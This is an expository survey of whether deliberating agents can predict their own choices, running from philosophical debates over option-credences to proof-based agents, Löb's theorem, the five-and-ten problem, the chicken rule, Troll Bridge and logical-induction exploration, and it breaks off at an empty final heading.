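Suppose the agent is choosing between option A, worth 10 units of utility, and option B, worth 8. Someone offers it a bet on B that costs 6 and pays 10. The net gain of 4 makes B worth 12, so the agent buys the bet and does B. It would do the same if the bet cost 96 and paid 100, because the gain would still be 4. But it would refuse a bet that cost 1.50 and paid 2.50. The ratio of price to payout is the same as in the first bet, but the gain is only 1, which makes B worth 9, less than A.

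Someone betting on rain cares about the ratio of price to stake, whereas this agent cares only about the difference between them. It would pay 96 for a bet that returns 100 if it does B, but that doesn't show it thought B 96% likely, because before the offer it would have expected to do A. Since its betting rate doesn't measure a prior expectation, Spohn concludes that the agent has no probabilities for its options.

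Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes the agent is certain to do B once it has bought the bet. With even a 5% doubt, the bet that costs 96 would be a poor one, because its expected value would be 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × (10 − 96) = 7.1, and the agent can have 10 by doing A without a bet. The agent could have no doubt if it were certain of its own rationality. But an agent that is certain it is rational, and can work out which option is rational, is also certain what it will choose. Spohn's argument for the strong version would then rest on denying the weak one.

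A revised argument needs only the premise that the offer changes what the agent expects. Before the offer, the agent thinks it will probably do A. Afterwards, it thinks it will probably take the bet and do B, so the bet cannot measure the earlier probability. Rabinowicz replies that this argument proves too much, because offering a bet on what the agent will do next week would also change its expectations. Defenders of the thesis could say that for next week's act, we should imagine a bet that the agent forgets immediately after making it, but that the agent has no time to forget a bet on a present choice.

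Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, but concludes that probabilities need not correspond to betting rates. Hájek agrees and gives an example that involves no decision. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would expect to lie awake.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could reveal an option-credence without changing it. Suppose the agent thinks it 20% likely that it will do B. It is offered a deal involving a bet that pays 10 if it does B. If it accepts, the other party will decide whether the agent buys or sells the bet at a price C. Buying has an expected value of 2 − C, and selling has an expected value of C − 2. If the agent has no idea which it will have to do and wants to avoid an expected loss in either case, it will accept only if C is 2, which reveals its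 20% credence. The arrangement gives it no new motive to do B or to avoid it. However, an agent would rarely know so little about the other party's intentions, so this is not a practical way to measure option-credences.

Who is right in this dispute depends on what a probability is. Liu and Price start from Frank Ramsey's 1926 definition of degrees of belief in terms of an agent's choices among gambles. In Ramsey's system, a bet on the agent's present act only adds a reward to that act, so the strong version is true. It becomes false if we extend the system, for instance by giving the agent a phone that estimates what the agent will do and counting those estimates as the agent's own.

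### Levi's argument

Levi also argues from bets, but he considers the act and the bet together. Suppose the options are again A, worth 10, and B, worth 8, and a bet on A costs 5 and pays only 5.

| | Buy the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | 10 | 10 |
| Do B | 3 | 8 |

The agent loses nothing by buying the bet and doing A, so it is willing to pay the full stake. Its betting rate for A is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, it is certain that it will do A. But by the weak version, an option the agent is certain it will not take is not available to it. A is then the only option, so the rule "choose the better option" has nothing to exclude. Levi holds that a rule of choice must sometimes exclude something the agent could have chosen, so he rejects the assumption that the agent assigns probabilities to its options.

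According to Rabinowicz, willingness to buy the bet and do A does not imply willingness to buy the bet on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be ready to change lanes and accelerate, but not ready to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Levi answers that the agent can have no such doubt, because it controls both the bet and the act and can choose the combination. Someone who has to consider the bet by itself does not control the act, and so is not deliberating about whether to do it.

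Levi's answer is right about the case, but it also explains why the price the agent will pay for a bet on its own choice does not show what it believes. The agent will pay the full stake because it can make sure it wins. Levi grants that this betting rate does not reveal a degree of belief, and says that the argument was always conditional on treating betting rates as probabilities. An agent may have other probabilities for its options, but in Levi's view they are useless because they cannot guide its bets or its choice.

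Hájek disputes a different step. An agent may be certain that it will choose rationally and still need time to work out which option is rational. Until then, it can take both options seriously. An ideal reasoner would see the answer at once and so would not need to deliberate. Even someone certain that they will order the red wine can still order the white.

Hieronymi (2026) develops this last point in *Prediction and Decision* through what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. Suppose a close friend is sure that you will decide to adopt a child, and you are sure too because you trust your friend's judgement. But the decision is large, and you do not yet see the reasons as your friend expects you will. You still have to make up your mind, and as the reasons become clearer, your confidence in the prediction can only grow.

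Hieronymi holds that a decision is pointless when the outcome does not depend on it. If a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does, the outcome is uncertain but the patient has nothing to decide. The adoption is certain only because you are certain to decide on it, so the decision still has a point. This is a good reason to reject the weak version. Its defenders could say that you must set the forecast aside while you decide, but nothing in the example seems to require this.

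### Gaps in an agent's credences

Hájek's own case against the strong version starts with the moment when deliberation begins. Suppose that in the afternoon a diner thinks it 50% likely that they will order red wine. On the strong version, they must stop assigning this a probability when they begin to deliberate that evening, and can assign one again once they have decided. But on the standard view, people should change their probabilities only in response to evidence, and starting to deliberate is not evidence about what they will order.

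People also seem to make such judgements while they deliberate. The diner can judge that they are more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. Someone weighing two job offers will naturally think they are more likely to accept one if that university adds $10,000 to the salary. Suppose you predict a stranger's choice from detailed information and then discover that you are the stranger. It would be odd if you had to give up the prediction, since you have more evidence than anyone else. You know your past choices and can feel which way you are leaning.

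Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that gaps of this kind are common and harmless. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something new, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. During that time it would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she has not yet reached a new figure. The example answers the complaint that gaps would be strange, but it does not show that deliberation has to produce a gap. Liu and Price agree that Marple could keep the old figure in mind while she thinks.

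Liu and Price's main argument draws on the philosopher Richard Moran. If you want to know whether you believe that it is raining, you consider the weather, not your own mind. If you want to know what you are going to do and have not yet decided, you consider what to do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a guest house who asks at breakfast whether you will have toast, and then whether you expect to order toast today. If you are still making up your mind, the second question only repeats the first. The part of the thesis they accept is that deliberating about an act crowds out an observer's kind of enquiry, in which you treat your own habits as evidence of what you will do. You may still have an option-credence that comes from your deliberation so far, such as a growing inclination towards toast.

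This core fits much of what Hájek defends, since the job candidate's changing probability could reflect a changing inclination. It is harder to reconcile with Hieronymi's example, in which you get your forecast from a friend and keep it while you deliberate. The core is more convincing as a claim about what a forecast can do. A forecast that you will adopt a child does not answer the question of whether to adopt one, no matter how well supported the forecast is.

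### Forecasting one's own failures

Vavova argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* that Hájek misses the best version of the thesis because he considers only easy choices, such as which wine to order. Her example is someone who wants to run a marathon but has kept only 30% of their past exercise resolutions. In a variant, the runner always keeps such resolutions but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the marathon through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners, but the runners should not think of their chances in the same way, because a runner can decide to keep training but cannot decide to win the lottery. A runner who treats a poor record like bad luck in a lottery makes a mistake, and may give up and fail as a result.

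Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction, because the same evidence has a different role for someone who is deciding what to do. This is plausible, but it gives the runner no reason to reject the 30% forecast. The runner can accept the figure and still treat the training as up to them. She does not conclude that the runner should ignore the record, which shows how hard the training will be and what help the runner may need. Smokers who know how often people fail to quit can similarly arrange support before they try. Hieronymi thinks that evidence of one's own weakness can both support a forecast and help with planning.

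Keeping up the training also takes many later choices, and Spohn's and Levi's arguments do not apply to those. White argues that people need to forecast their later choices to manage their faults. Suppose it would be best to call your mother and be kind to her, but you know that once you are on the phone you will probably say something cruel. It may be right not to call, even though you could be kind and the cruelty would be your free choice.

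White adds that people should not exploit their own expected failings. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. In another version, he tells it now because he would otherwise let it out later, when it would do more harm. Pierre makes the same forecast in both versions, so making it is not the fault. He goes wrong in the first version by using the forecast to justify a benefit that a loyal friend would have to forgo.

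### Decision theories that use option-credences

Spohn had a simpler argument for the strong version, that an agent's credences about which option it will take play no part in its choice. The agent takes the option it likes best, however likely it was to do so. This holds in Newcomb's problem under both evidential and causal decision theory. Rabinowicz notes that an agent can have the conditional probabilities that evidential decision theory uses without having probabilities for the options themselves. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes whatever the probability that the opaque box is full.

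In other problems, however, causal decision theory's recommendation depends on a probability like p. This is the agent's overall probability, not its probability given one act or the other, as David Lewis insisted in a passage that Neal quotes. It is tied to the agent's option-credences. Suppose the agent thinks the box is 99% likely to be full if it takes one box and 1% likely if it takes both. If q is its option-credence for taking one box, then p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). An agent that thinks the box is 80% likely to be full must therefore think it is about 81% likely to take one box.

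In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, this connection matters. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted where he will be and will wait for him there. The man can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and he will survive if Death is in the other city. Suppose that Death's predictions are 90% reliable, that survival is worth 1 and death 0, and that the man's option-credence for Aleppo is q. He then thinks that Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. The causal expected utilities are as follows:

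| Option-credence for Aleppo | Value of going to Aleppo (0.9 − 0.8q) | Value of staying in Damascus (0.1 + 0.8q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The more he leans towards one city, the better the other one looks. Rabinowicz counts this in favour of option-credences, because they explain why the man keeps changing his mind. Hájek argues that causal decision theory needs them in cases like this. Without a value for q, the man has no probability for where Death is, and so cannot calculate what either journey is worth. The case also limits the claim that option-credences are of no use. The fact that the man will probably go to Aleppo is evidence about where Death is waiting, though it is not in itself a reason for or against going.

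Brian Skyrms built a theory of deliberation on this kind of feedback. The agent starts with some option-credences, calculates each option's expected utility, raises its credence in those that do better than its present mixture, and calculates again. At q = 0.7, the mixture is worth 0.7 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.66, or about 0.44. Staying is worth more, so q falls, and if the steps are small enough it settles at 1/2. Frank Arntzenius treats the agent's final credences as its decision. That decision is stable but leaves open which road the man should take.

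Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, because he thinks it requires option-credences, which he rejects. The problem usually comes with a figure for the predictor's reliability. If this figure is the probability of each choice given the prediction, the agent can work out the probability of a full box given each choice only by assigning probabilities to the predictions, which would also fix its option-credences. But if the figure is instead the probability of each prediction given the choice, as in the calculation above, evidential decision theory needs no option-credences.

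Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, later added a test called ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility assuming the agent has made a final decision to take it. If an agent in Newcomb's problem has decided to take one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so carrying out the decision is worth $990,000, but switching to both boxes is worth $991,000. One-boxing therefore fails the test. If the agent has decided to take both boxes, carrying out the decision is worth $11,000 and switching to one box is worth $10,000, so two-boxing passes. Neither city passes the test in Death in Damascus.

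The test needs probabilities conditional on the agent's own decision. Jeffrey calculated a conditional probability by dividing one unconditional probability by another, which requires the agent to have credences about which option it will choose. Treating conditional probabilities as basic could avoid this requirement, but the agent would still have to suppose that its choice is settled while it compares the alternatives. That fits badly with the view that an option is no longer available once the agent is certain not to take it.

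The tickle defence of evidential decision theory requires a different kind of self-knowledge. It is a reply to the smoking lesion problem, in which the theory seems to advise against harmless smoking. Ellery Eells and others argued that the lesion must cause smoking by affecting what people want, and that an agent can notice its own wants. Suppose that 80% of people with a certain urge to smoke have the lesion, whether or not they give in to the urge. An agent that feels the urge is already 80% confident that it has the lesion. Smoking would not raise that probability, so the agent may as well smoke.

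The defence works only if the agent knows its own motives and the lesion influences its choice only through them. If the agent does not notice the urge, smoking is still evidence of the lesion. Complete self-knowledge creates a different problem, because an agent that knows all its beliefs and desires, and the rule it follows, may be able to work out what it will do. It then gives its other options a probability of zero, so evidential decision theory cannot evaluate them. The defence also does not apply to what Neal counts as a genuine Newcomb's problem, where the choice remains evidence about the box whatever the agent knows about itself.

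### Knowing the rule but not what it recommends

An agent that knows which decision theory it follows may still not know what the theory recommends, because the recommendation depends on the agent's credences, its utilities and the acts open to it. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that these are not luminous, meaning that an agent cannot always know what they are. Nobody can tell by introspection, for example, whether their credence in something is 0.523924357 or 0.523924358.

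Such ignorance can cost an agent money. In one of their examples, Jane's credence that it will rain is exactly 1/2, but she is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that wins her $2 if her credence is not 1/2 and loses her $1 if it is. By her own estimate, the bet is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she takes it. She is bound to lose $1, because the credences that lead her to take the bet include her credence of 1/2 in rain.

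In a second example, Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is 50% sure of each. She can buy either or both of two bets for 25 cents each:

- The first pays $1 if it rains and her credence is 0.4.
- The second pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6.

If her credence is in fact 0.6, she thinks the first bet has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of winning and the second a 20% chance. She buys only the first, which cannot win because her credence is not 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, these estimates are reversed, so she buys only the second, which cannot win either. In both cases she loses 25 cents, whatever the weather.

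Isaacs and Levinstein propose "self-confident" decision theories, which calculate expected utility as if the agent were certain of its actual credences, utilities and options, even if it is not. They imagine a robot, Hal, that cannot be certain of its own credences. Its builder can still program it to act on credences that take its true situation for granted, and Hal would then refuse Jane's bets. The drawback is that Hal could not explain some of its choices. To win a nickel, it would bet its life that its credences are what they are, while thinking that it would probably die.

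Ordinary decision theories have a milder form of the same problem. If an agent thinks rain is likely but cannot tell how confident it is, it may be unable to tell whether its own theory recommends a bet on rain. More introspection could help this agent, but not one that always does the opposite of what it predicts it will do.

Uncertainty about which acts are available is harder to deal with. Isaacs and Levinstein describe John, who sees $100 on the pavement and bends down to pick it up. His back gives out, and he spends three days in hospital without the money. Picking up the $100 looked like his best available act, but he was never able to do it. John could not have allowed for his doubts by doing part of the act for part of the money. A program that stores its credences as numbers could look them up, but it could still be wrong about what it can do.

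## Agents that prove theorems about themselves

A program that can read its own source code could choose by proving theorems about itself. For each action a, it would look for a proof of "if I do a, I get u", then take the action with the highest u. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov worked out such agents from about 2010, as an exact version of updateless decision theory. Since such an agent relies only on logic, one can prove how knowing its own choice would affect it. It may take a $5 bill when it could have had a $10 bill, without believing anything false.

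### Choosing by proof

In these models, a program U represents the agent's whole world. U runs the agent's program, A, and returns the agent's payoff. For Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to find out which boxes the agent takes. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, points out that U has no input for the agent to adjust. Its output is a fixed mathematical fact, and so is A's. But the agent does not yet know these facts, and it can make a statement such as "A returns 1" true by returning 1.

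The agent looks for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements about what a program returns and what is provable. In PA, "if A does a, then U returns u" is false only if A does a and U returns something other than u, so if A does not do a, the statement is true for every u.

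An agent that will take one box can therefore truly state that if it takes both, it gets $1,000, and also that if it takes both, it gets $2,000. Nesov explains that this normally does no harm, because an agent that proved both statements could deduce that it will not take both boxes, which it normally cannot prove about itself. Each action then appears to have a single consequence.

This protection fails once the agent can prove that it will not do a, because it can then prove "if I do a, I get u" for any u. A statement provable only because the agent provably will not do a is called a spurious counterfactual.

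### Löb's theorem

For any statement P, PA can express the claim that P is provable in PA, which logicians write as □P. We believe that whatever PA proves is true, so one might expect PA to prove "if P is provable, then P" for every P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does this only for statements it can already prove. If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

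The proof uses the same device as a quine to construct a statement L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". It assumes that PA proves □P → P.

1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P". PA can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L is provable. Putting these together, it proves P.
2. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
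3. By assumption, PA proves "if P is provable, then P". It therefore proves "if L is provable, then P".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
5. PA can check this proof too, so it proves that L is provable. With step 3, it proves P.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. If P is a contradiction, then "if P is provable, then P" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction. Löb's theorem can also help agents, since programs that search for proofs about each other can use it to cooperate, even with the limits on proof length in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

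### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The program U returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 bill and 10 if it takes the $10 bill, and the agent has U's code and its own. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) describes how the agent might take the $5. Here A = 5 means that the agent takes the $5 bill, and A = 10 means that it takes the $10 bill. PA can carry out each step, but the two marked with an asterisk require knowing the order in which the agent searches for proofs.

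1. It follows from U's code that if A = 5, then U = 5.
2. \* The agent finds a proof of this before any proof of a different payoff for the $5 bill.
3. Suppose that A = 5 is provable. The agent takes only one bill, so it is also provable that A is not 10.
4. It is then provable that if A = 10, then U = 0, because the first half of this statement is provably false.
5. \* The agent finds a proof of this before any proof of a different payoff for the $10 bill.
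6. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5 bill, so A = 5.

Steps 3 to 6 prove that if A = 5 is provable, then A = 5. By Löb's theorem, A = 5 is provable. If PA is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, the agent takes the $5 bill.

The steps with asterisks cannot hold for every agent. Otherwise the same argument with the bills exchanged would prove that A = 10, and PA would be inconsistent. The steps hold for an agent that first looks for proofs that the $5 bill pays 5 and that the $10 bill pays 0, if it knows that it searches in this order.

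The statement that the agent gets $0 if it takes the $10 bill is true in PA's sense of "if", since the agent doesn't take that bill. Demski and Garrabrant emphasize that the agent would not correct itself by thinking longer. In their version, the agent takes the $10 bill by default and switches only if it finds a proof that the $5 bill pays more. If it searches long enough, it always finds one. A proof can only lead this agent to take the $5 bill, so the argument does not depend on which proof comes first.

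In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, shows that making the agent try short proofs first is not a reliable remedy. The agent would take the $10 here, because the proofs of the real payoffs are very short. But if U performs a long calculation before it pays out the $10, the proof of the real payoff has to follow that calculation. The spurious proof can skip it and stays about the same length, so it may be the shorter of the two.

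Slepnev's main example is an agent that accepts proofs from someone else and acts on them only if they are valid. The supplier looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5, although another action would yield 10. If the supplier finds this proof, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. The supplier can therefore choose the agent's action even though the agent checks every proof.

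### The first payoff the agent tests

Benson-Tilsen describes exactly when this happens. His agent has an oracle that determines whether any statement is provable in PA. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first u for which "if I do this, I get u" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. In a tie, it takes the higher-numbered action, which we can let be taking the $10 bill.

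For each action, only the real payoff and the first payoff tested affect the result. The real payoff is always provable, so the search stops there at the latest. If it stops earlier, two different payoffs are provable for the same action, so the agent provably does not take that action. Every payoff is then provable for that action, so the search stops at the first one tested.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $5 bill only if two conditions hold. The real payoff of 5 must be higher than the first payoff tested for the $10 bill, and so must the first payoff tested for the $5 bill. If the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, the results are as follows:

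| First payoff tested for the $5 bill | 0 tested first for the $10 bill | 5 tested first for the $10 bill | 10 tested first for the $10 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 |
| 5 | Takes $5 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 |
| 10 | Takes $5 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 |

Suppose an agent first tests the values 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill. If it were provable that the agent will not take the $10 bill, the agent would record those values and so would not take the $10 bill. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the agent will not take the $10 bill, and the agent leaves with $5.

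Now suppose the agent first tests 10 for both bills. If PA proved that the agent will not take the $10 bill, the agent would record 10 for that bill. The other bill could at best tie, so the agent would take the $10 bill, and PA would have proved something false. Because PA is sound, no such proof exists, and the agent takes the $10 bill.

Most of the search orders in the table lead to the right bill, but an agent may have to fix its search order before it knows what its options are worth. Suppose it faces two numbered envelopes and first tests a payoff of 7 for each. Envelope 1 holds $100 and envelope 2 holds $8. If the agent provably does not take envelope 1, it records 7 for envelope 1 and either 7 or 8 for envelope 2. It takes envelope 2 in both cases, because it breaks ties in favor of envelope 2. By Löb's theorem, the agent provably does not take envelope 1, so it gives up $92.

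Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of search order rules out such losses whatever the real payoffs are. For every action, the agent must start with the highest payoff any action could have, or with a symbol that counts as higher than every number. If it starts lower, a case like the envelopes can occur.

### The chicken rule

Nesov had already proposed a rule with the same effect. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) published the first proof that uses this rule with an oracle. Before looking for payoffs, the agent checks for each action *a* whether PA proves that the agent will not do *a*. If so, the agent does *a* at once. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve.

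If PA is sound, the agent never has to act on this rule, which looks reckless because it would make the agent do even something terrible after proving that it wouldn't. If PA proved that the agent will not do a, the agent would do a, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So PA contains no such proof about any of the agent's actions. The program Contrary from the diagonal argument also acts against forecasts of its own choice, but its forecasting method must give an answer, whereas a search for proofs may find none.

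This rule blocks the argument for taking the $5 bill. If A = 5 were provable, A ≠ 10 would be provable too, and the agent would immediately take the $10 bill.

Slepnev applies the rule to Newcomb's problem. PA can prove from U's code alone that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Suppose PA also proved that one-boxing yields $42. PA would then prove that the agent will not take one box, so the chicken rule would make it take one box, and PA would be unsound. The agent therefore finds only the real payoffs and takes one box.

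Benson-Tilsen regards starting with the highest payoff as a form of the same rule. An agent can start with a symbol that ranks above every number. If PA then proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent records that symbol as the action's payoff and takes an action with that recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen concludes as a corollary that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best outcome. The corollary is about agents that have an oracle, use a simple search order and know that order, so it does not show that every reasoner needs the rule.

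Later designs build the rule into the search. The agent checks whether any action provably leads to the best possible outcome, then to the second-best, and so on. If the agent provably did not take some action, that action would provably lead to the best outcome, so the agent would take it or another action with the same proven result. *Musings on Exploration* describes this as an implicit form of exploration.

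*A solution to spurious counterfactuals* (2023) presents a version that needs no oracle. Suppose the shortest proof of an action's real payoff has n steps. While the agent looks for this proof, it also looks for a proof that it will not take the action, and if it finds such a proof, it takes the action. If PA is consistent, any proof that the agent will not take the action must then have more than n steps. The agent therefore finds the proof of the real payoff before it could derive a payoff from its own refusal. It can widen the margin by continuing to look for a proof of refusal for another hundred steps.

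### What the rule costs

The rule prevents the agent from proving what it will do, and Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge. The agent's ignorance is limited, however. It cannot prove in PA that it will take the $10 bill, but an observer who also assumes that PA is sound can prove this in a few lines, as above, and can therefore know a choice that the agent cannot.

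Self-knowledge is not always harmful in Benson-Tilsen's model. One example is the agent that first tests 10 for both bills. If it provably does not take the $5 bill, it records 10 for both and takes the $10 bill, which wins ties. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that this agent will not take the $5 bill. The agent can know its choice and still choose well, because its spurious belief about the $5 bill only makes that bill tie with the $10 bill. In the original problem, the spurious belief did harm because it made the better option look worse. The explicit chicken rule is stricter than necessary here, since it also rules out harmless self-knowledge.

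Another worry is that an agent that could edit its own code might delete the rule. From outside, the rule looks like code that never runs, yet deleting it could cost the agent $5. The agent itself cannot prove that the rule never runs, because that would mean proving that PA does not prove some particular statement. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so the agent would also have proved that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. As far as the agent can prove, the rule might therefore cause a disastrous action. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether the agent would delete it.

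*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the general question of when agents preserve their own properties over time. Earlier work considered agents that had to prove their actions would meet some standard, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for them. Stuart Armstrong observed that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory. These results improve the prospects for agents that would leave their own decision rule unchanged, but the chicken rule was designed for agents that rely on proof.

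The rule can also interfere with cooperation. Suppose two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ only in the order they check their actions. The first starts by checking for a proof that it won't defect, and the second starts by checking for a proof that it won't cooperate. If PA were inconsistent, everything would be provable, so the first program would defect and the second would cooperate. PA cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that the two will make the same move. The usual argument for cooperating therefore fails, even though these checks never succeed.

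An evidential agent that reasons with probabilities cannot evaluate an action it is certain it will not take, so the natural counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in a framework for logical probabilities by Paul Christiano and others, this rule might only make the action's probability infinitesimal, which means smaller than any ordinary positive number but not zero.

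### Troll Bridge

The most serious objection to the chicken rule is that it allows a new kind of bad proof. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a small case in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so yields 10.

PA cannot prove this, so the agent takes action 2. If PA could prove it, the agent would take action 1, PA could prove that it does, and PA would then prove its own consistency. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves that if the agent takes action 1, then PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. Yet PA is consistent as far as anyone knows, so action 1 would seem to be worth 10.

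PA has no proof that the agent will not take action 1, so this is not a spurious counterfactual of the earlier kind. The case is a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could separate genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones.

Abram Demski illustrates the problem with a story in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying off it. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the probabilistic version, the agent normally takes the action with the higher expected utility, but it also follows the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule.

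The agent's beliefs respect logic, so it is certain of whatever it can prove. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It did not do so for the sake of expected utility, because it was certain of −10 for crossing and could have had 0.
3. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge.
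4. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to a payoff of −10, so it stays off the bridge. It does not decide this by weighing risk. It would still refuse to cross if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001, although it has no reason to think an explosion likely.

A commenter on the post considers the reasoning sensible in a version where the agent needs proof that crossing is safe. If such an agent crossed, it would have proved its own consistency, and so it would be inconsistent. Demski accepts that such an agent should not cross. Refusing to cross is harder to justify for the probabilistic agent, because it should be able to judge that its logic is probably sound and accept a small risk.

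*Troll Bridge* compares the mistake to an evidential agent's refusal to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Both agents avoid an act only because it would be a sign of something wrong with them. The chicken rule contributes to the mistake. It keeps every action possible in the agent's reasoning, but an agent that imagines crossing may be able to explain it only by supposing that the rule was triggered.

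The problem counts against the rule as a general account of counterfactuals, even though trolls that punish one clause in an agent's code are an artificial threat and Demski allows that the problem may be too hard. He describes a catch-22 in which agents need the rule to block ordinary spurious proofs, but the rule lets in other, much rarer ones. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he notes that an agent can also pass the test by being causal in a broad sense. Such an agent would evaluate crossing using a separate notion of what crossing would bring about, instead of adding "I cross" to its beliefs and drawing conclusions. This leaves the original problem of what that notion should be.

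### Uncertainty about one's own computation

Real agents are never quite certain what they will do, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty does not solve the problem. It lets an agent assign a value to an action it does not take, without making that value sensible. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably do other harmful things too. It therefore expects going right to turn out badly, so it goes left even if the right path is better.

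Small random errors also cause trouble in problems with copies, as Slepnev pointed out in the comments on his 2012 post. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, the agent's program and the predictor's copy each make an independent error 1% of the time. An error by the agent is then no evidence of an error by the copy, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better whichever choice the program normally makes, as in causal decision theory. For one-boxing to look better, the copies would have to make their errors together, and the model would have to specify in advance where all the copies are.

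A more principled approach lets the agent be uncertain about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, so an agent that knows its own source code should already be certain of its choice. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language and improves them over time. These include statements about the outputs of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities. It works like a market in which traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. An agent could use it to estimate what its own program will return before the program has finished.

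This does not by itself solve the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent faces the problem every day and takes whichever bill has the higher expected payoff, conditional on taking that bill. A trader with most of the market's money bets that the $10 bill will pay nothing if the agent takes it. The bet lowers the expected payoff of the $10 bill, so the agent takes the $5 bill. The bet is then void, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat it the next day. The agent may take the $5 bill forever, since it never sees what the $10 bill would have paid.

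The usual remedy is exploration. The agent takes any action whose probability falls below some small threshold, such as 1%. It then sometimes takes the $10 bill, the bad bets lose money, and it learns to take the $10 bill on all but about 1% of days. This is the chicken rule with a threshold above zero. Unlike the original rule, it is sometimes triggered, so an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes take a bad action merely because it was unlikely to take it. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

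Exploration also shows an agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A theft that happens once, at random, may have little effect on whether the agent gets the job. The agent could therefore learn from exploration that stealing is worthwhile, even though the interviewer would never hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

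The same effect appears in a version of the five-and-ten problem with a bonus. Each day the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the probability its market assigns to it taking the $5 bill. With a 1% exploration rate, an agent that almost always takes the $5 would earn about $104 a day. But the market has set the probability before the agent explores, so taking the $10 bill earns $5 more that day. The agent learns to take the $10 bill and earns about $11 a day.

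### Proposals since 2023

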